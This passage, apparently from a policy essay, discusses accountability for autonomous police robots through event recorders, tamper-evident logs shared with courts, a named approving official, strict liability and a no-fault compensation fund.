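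Under the proposals, manufacturers would need a way to disable robots or take them back from a police force that breaks the law, another requirement that a sealed robot could hardly meet. This is a useful protection, but it also gives a private company, and anyone who breaks into its systems, the power to switch off the police's equipment.

The proposed log is weak in this case because it records only what humans told the robot to do. If Officer Lee turned the key at eight in the morning and nobody gave another command that day, the log would contain one line with her name on it. That would mislead investigators by directing them to the person with the least control.

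A robot that acts alone therefore also needs an event recorder, like an aircraft's flight recorder. It should save the camera images and other sensor data, the software version, each classification with its confidence, every order the robot gave, each arm movement and any press of the stop button. Investigators could then feed the original images into a saved copy of the model. If the copy also classified the phone as a handgun, the fault would be in the model or its threshold, and they would turn to the manufacturer and the official who approved it. If the copy recognised a phone, they would look for a failing part, a late software change or tampering. The copy's score might occasionally differ slightly even when nothing was wrong, because some computers do not perform calculations in the same order each time. Investigators should therefore run it many times and on the same type of hardware.

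Storage is a practical problem but not a serious one. If the sensors produce eight megabytes of data a second, each robot generates about 460 gigabytes over a 16-hour day. Keeping only five minutes around each of 12 daily stops would reduce that to about 29 gigabytes. Keeping less data also helps protect the privacy of everyone else on the street. But a recorder triggered by the robot's decisions will miss a gunman the robot failed to notice, so the police should also keep a small random sample from the rest of the day.

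The police force should not be the only one to hold the recordings, because it may be the defendant. The robot could compute a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, and officers at the depot could send these codes to a court or an inspector every night. The court or inspector could then easily detect any later change to a recording. The police could still lose the whole robot, so if they can't produce a recording, a court should be able to assume that it would have counted against them.

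### A name on the approval

A recorder can show that the model was at fault without showing who decided it was good enough to use. A police force could solve this by naming one official who must approve each version. Her approval would state the software version, the tests and their error rates, the known weaknesses, and the places, hours and kinds of force she allowed. The California DMV has announced similar rules for driverless cars. Before deploying ordinary-sized cars commercially, a manufacturer must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase and present a structured argument that the cars are safe.

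The official who signs for the robots could become a crumple zone herself. A mayor who has promised robots by the summer could find a junior manager to sign for them, then dismiss him the first time a robot breaks someone's wrist. The official should be senior, have her own budget for tests and be able to refuse without losing her job. If the mayor overrules her, his name should go on the approval instead. When she leaves, her successor should have to read the file and either sign again or withdraw the robots, so that someone still in office can explain the decision.

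### Paying without proof of fault

Under strict liability, the man would be entitled to compensation without having to prove that anyone was careless. Sinclair (2018), in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, recommends strict liability when an autonomous police machine uses lethal force in error, partly to reassure the public that somebody will be accountable. He also wants police robots to have less power to kill as they become more autonomous, and would allow them on ordinary street patrol only with a human partner.

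Strict liability should probably cover nonlethal errors as well as lethal ones. The man with the broken wrist has as much trouble proving what happened inside the software as a dead man's family would, and far more people will have injuries like his.

Strict liability can also make it worthwhile to find faults early. In the earlier example, a faulty fleet made about 576 wrongful stops before the police noticed the problem after two months. Suppose $2,000 is due in compensation for each wrongful stop, and a $300,000 testing programme would have revealed the fault within a week, after about 67 wrongful stops.

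| | Cost without the tests | Cost with the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Only one victim in 20 can prove fault | About $58,000 | About $307,000 |
| Every victim receives compensation | About $1,152,000 | About $434,000 |

If the victims had to prove fault, a city that cared only about money would skip the tests. Under strict liability, it would save about $718,000 by paying for them. The incentive is weaker in practice, because taxpayers fund the damages and the police chief may never be affected. Taking part of the damages from the police budget would help, though an underfunded force might cut services the public needs more than the robots.

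Isaacs and colleagues propose a fund modelled on the American programme for vaccine injuries. That programme, financed by a tax on vaccines, pays people who suffer rare harm from a vaccine without requiring them to prove fault. Manufacturers and police forces would pay into the robot fund, and regulators would set the amount for each product according to its features, its safety mechanisms and past claims. A robot that could grab people would presumably require a larger payment than one that only talked to them. Qualified immunity would not apply, because the victim would be claiming from the fund rather than suing an officer. The fund could also cover violations of constitutional rights, so the woman who got up unhurt after ten minutes on the pavement might receive something.

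If the fund pays everyone promptly, nobody may look into the cause of the injuries. Injured people who have been paid are less likely to sue, and lawsuits are one of the main ways the public sees internal police records. The fund should therefore publish its findings on every claim, including the software version and the name of the official who approved that version. If 30 people have broken wrists and the same version injured 28 of them, a journalist could use the findings to spot the pattern and question the official responsible.
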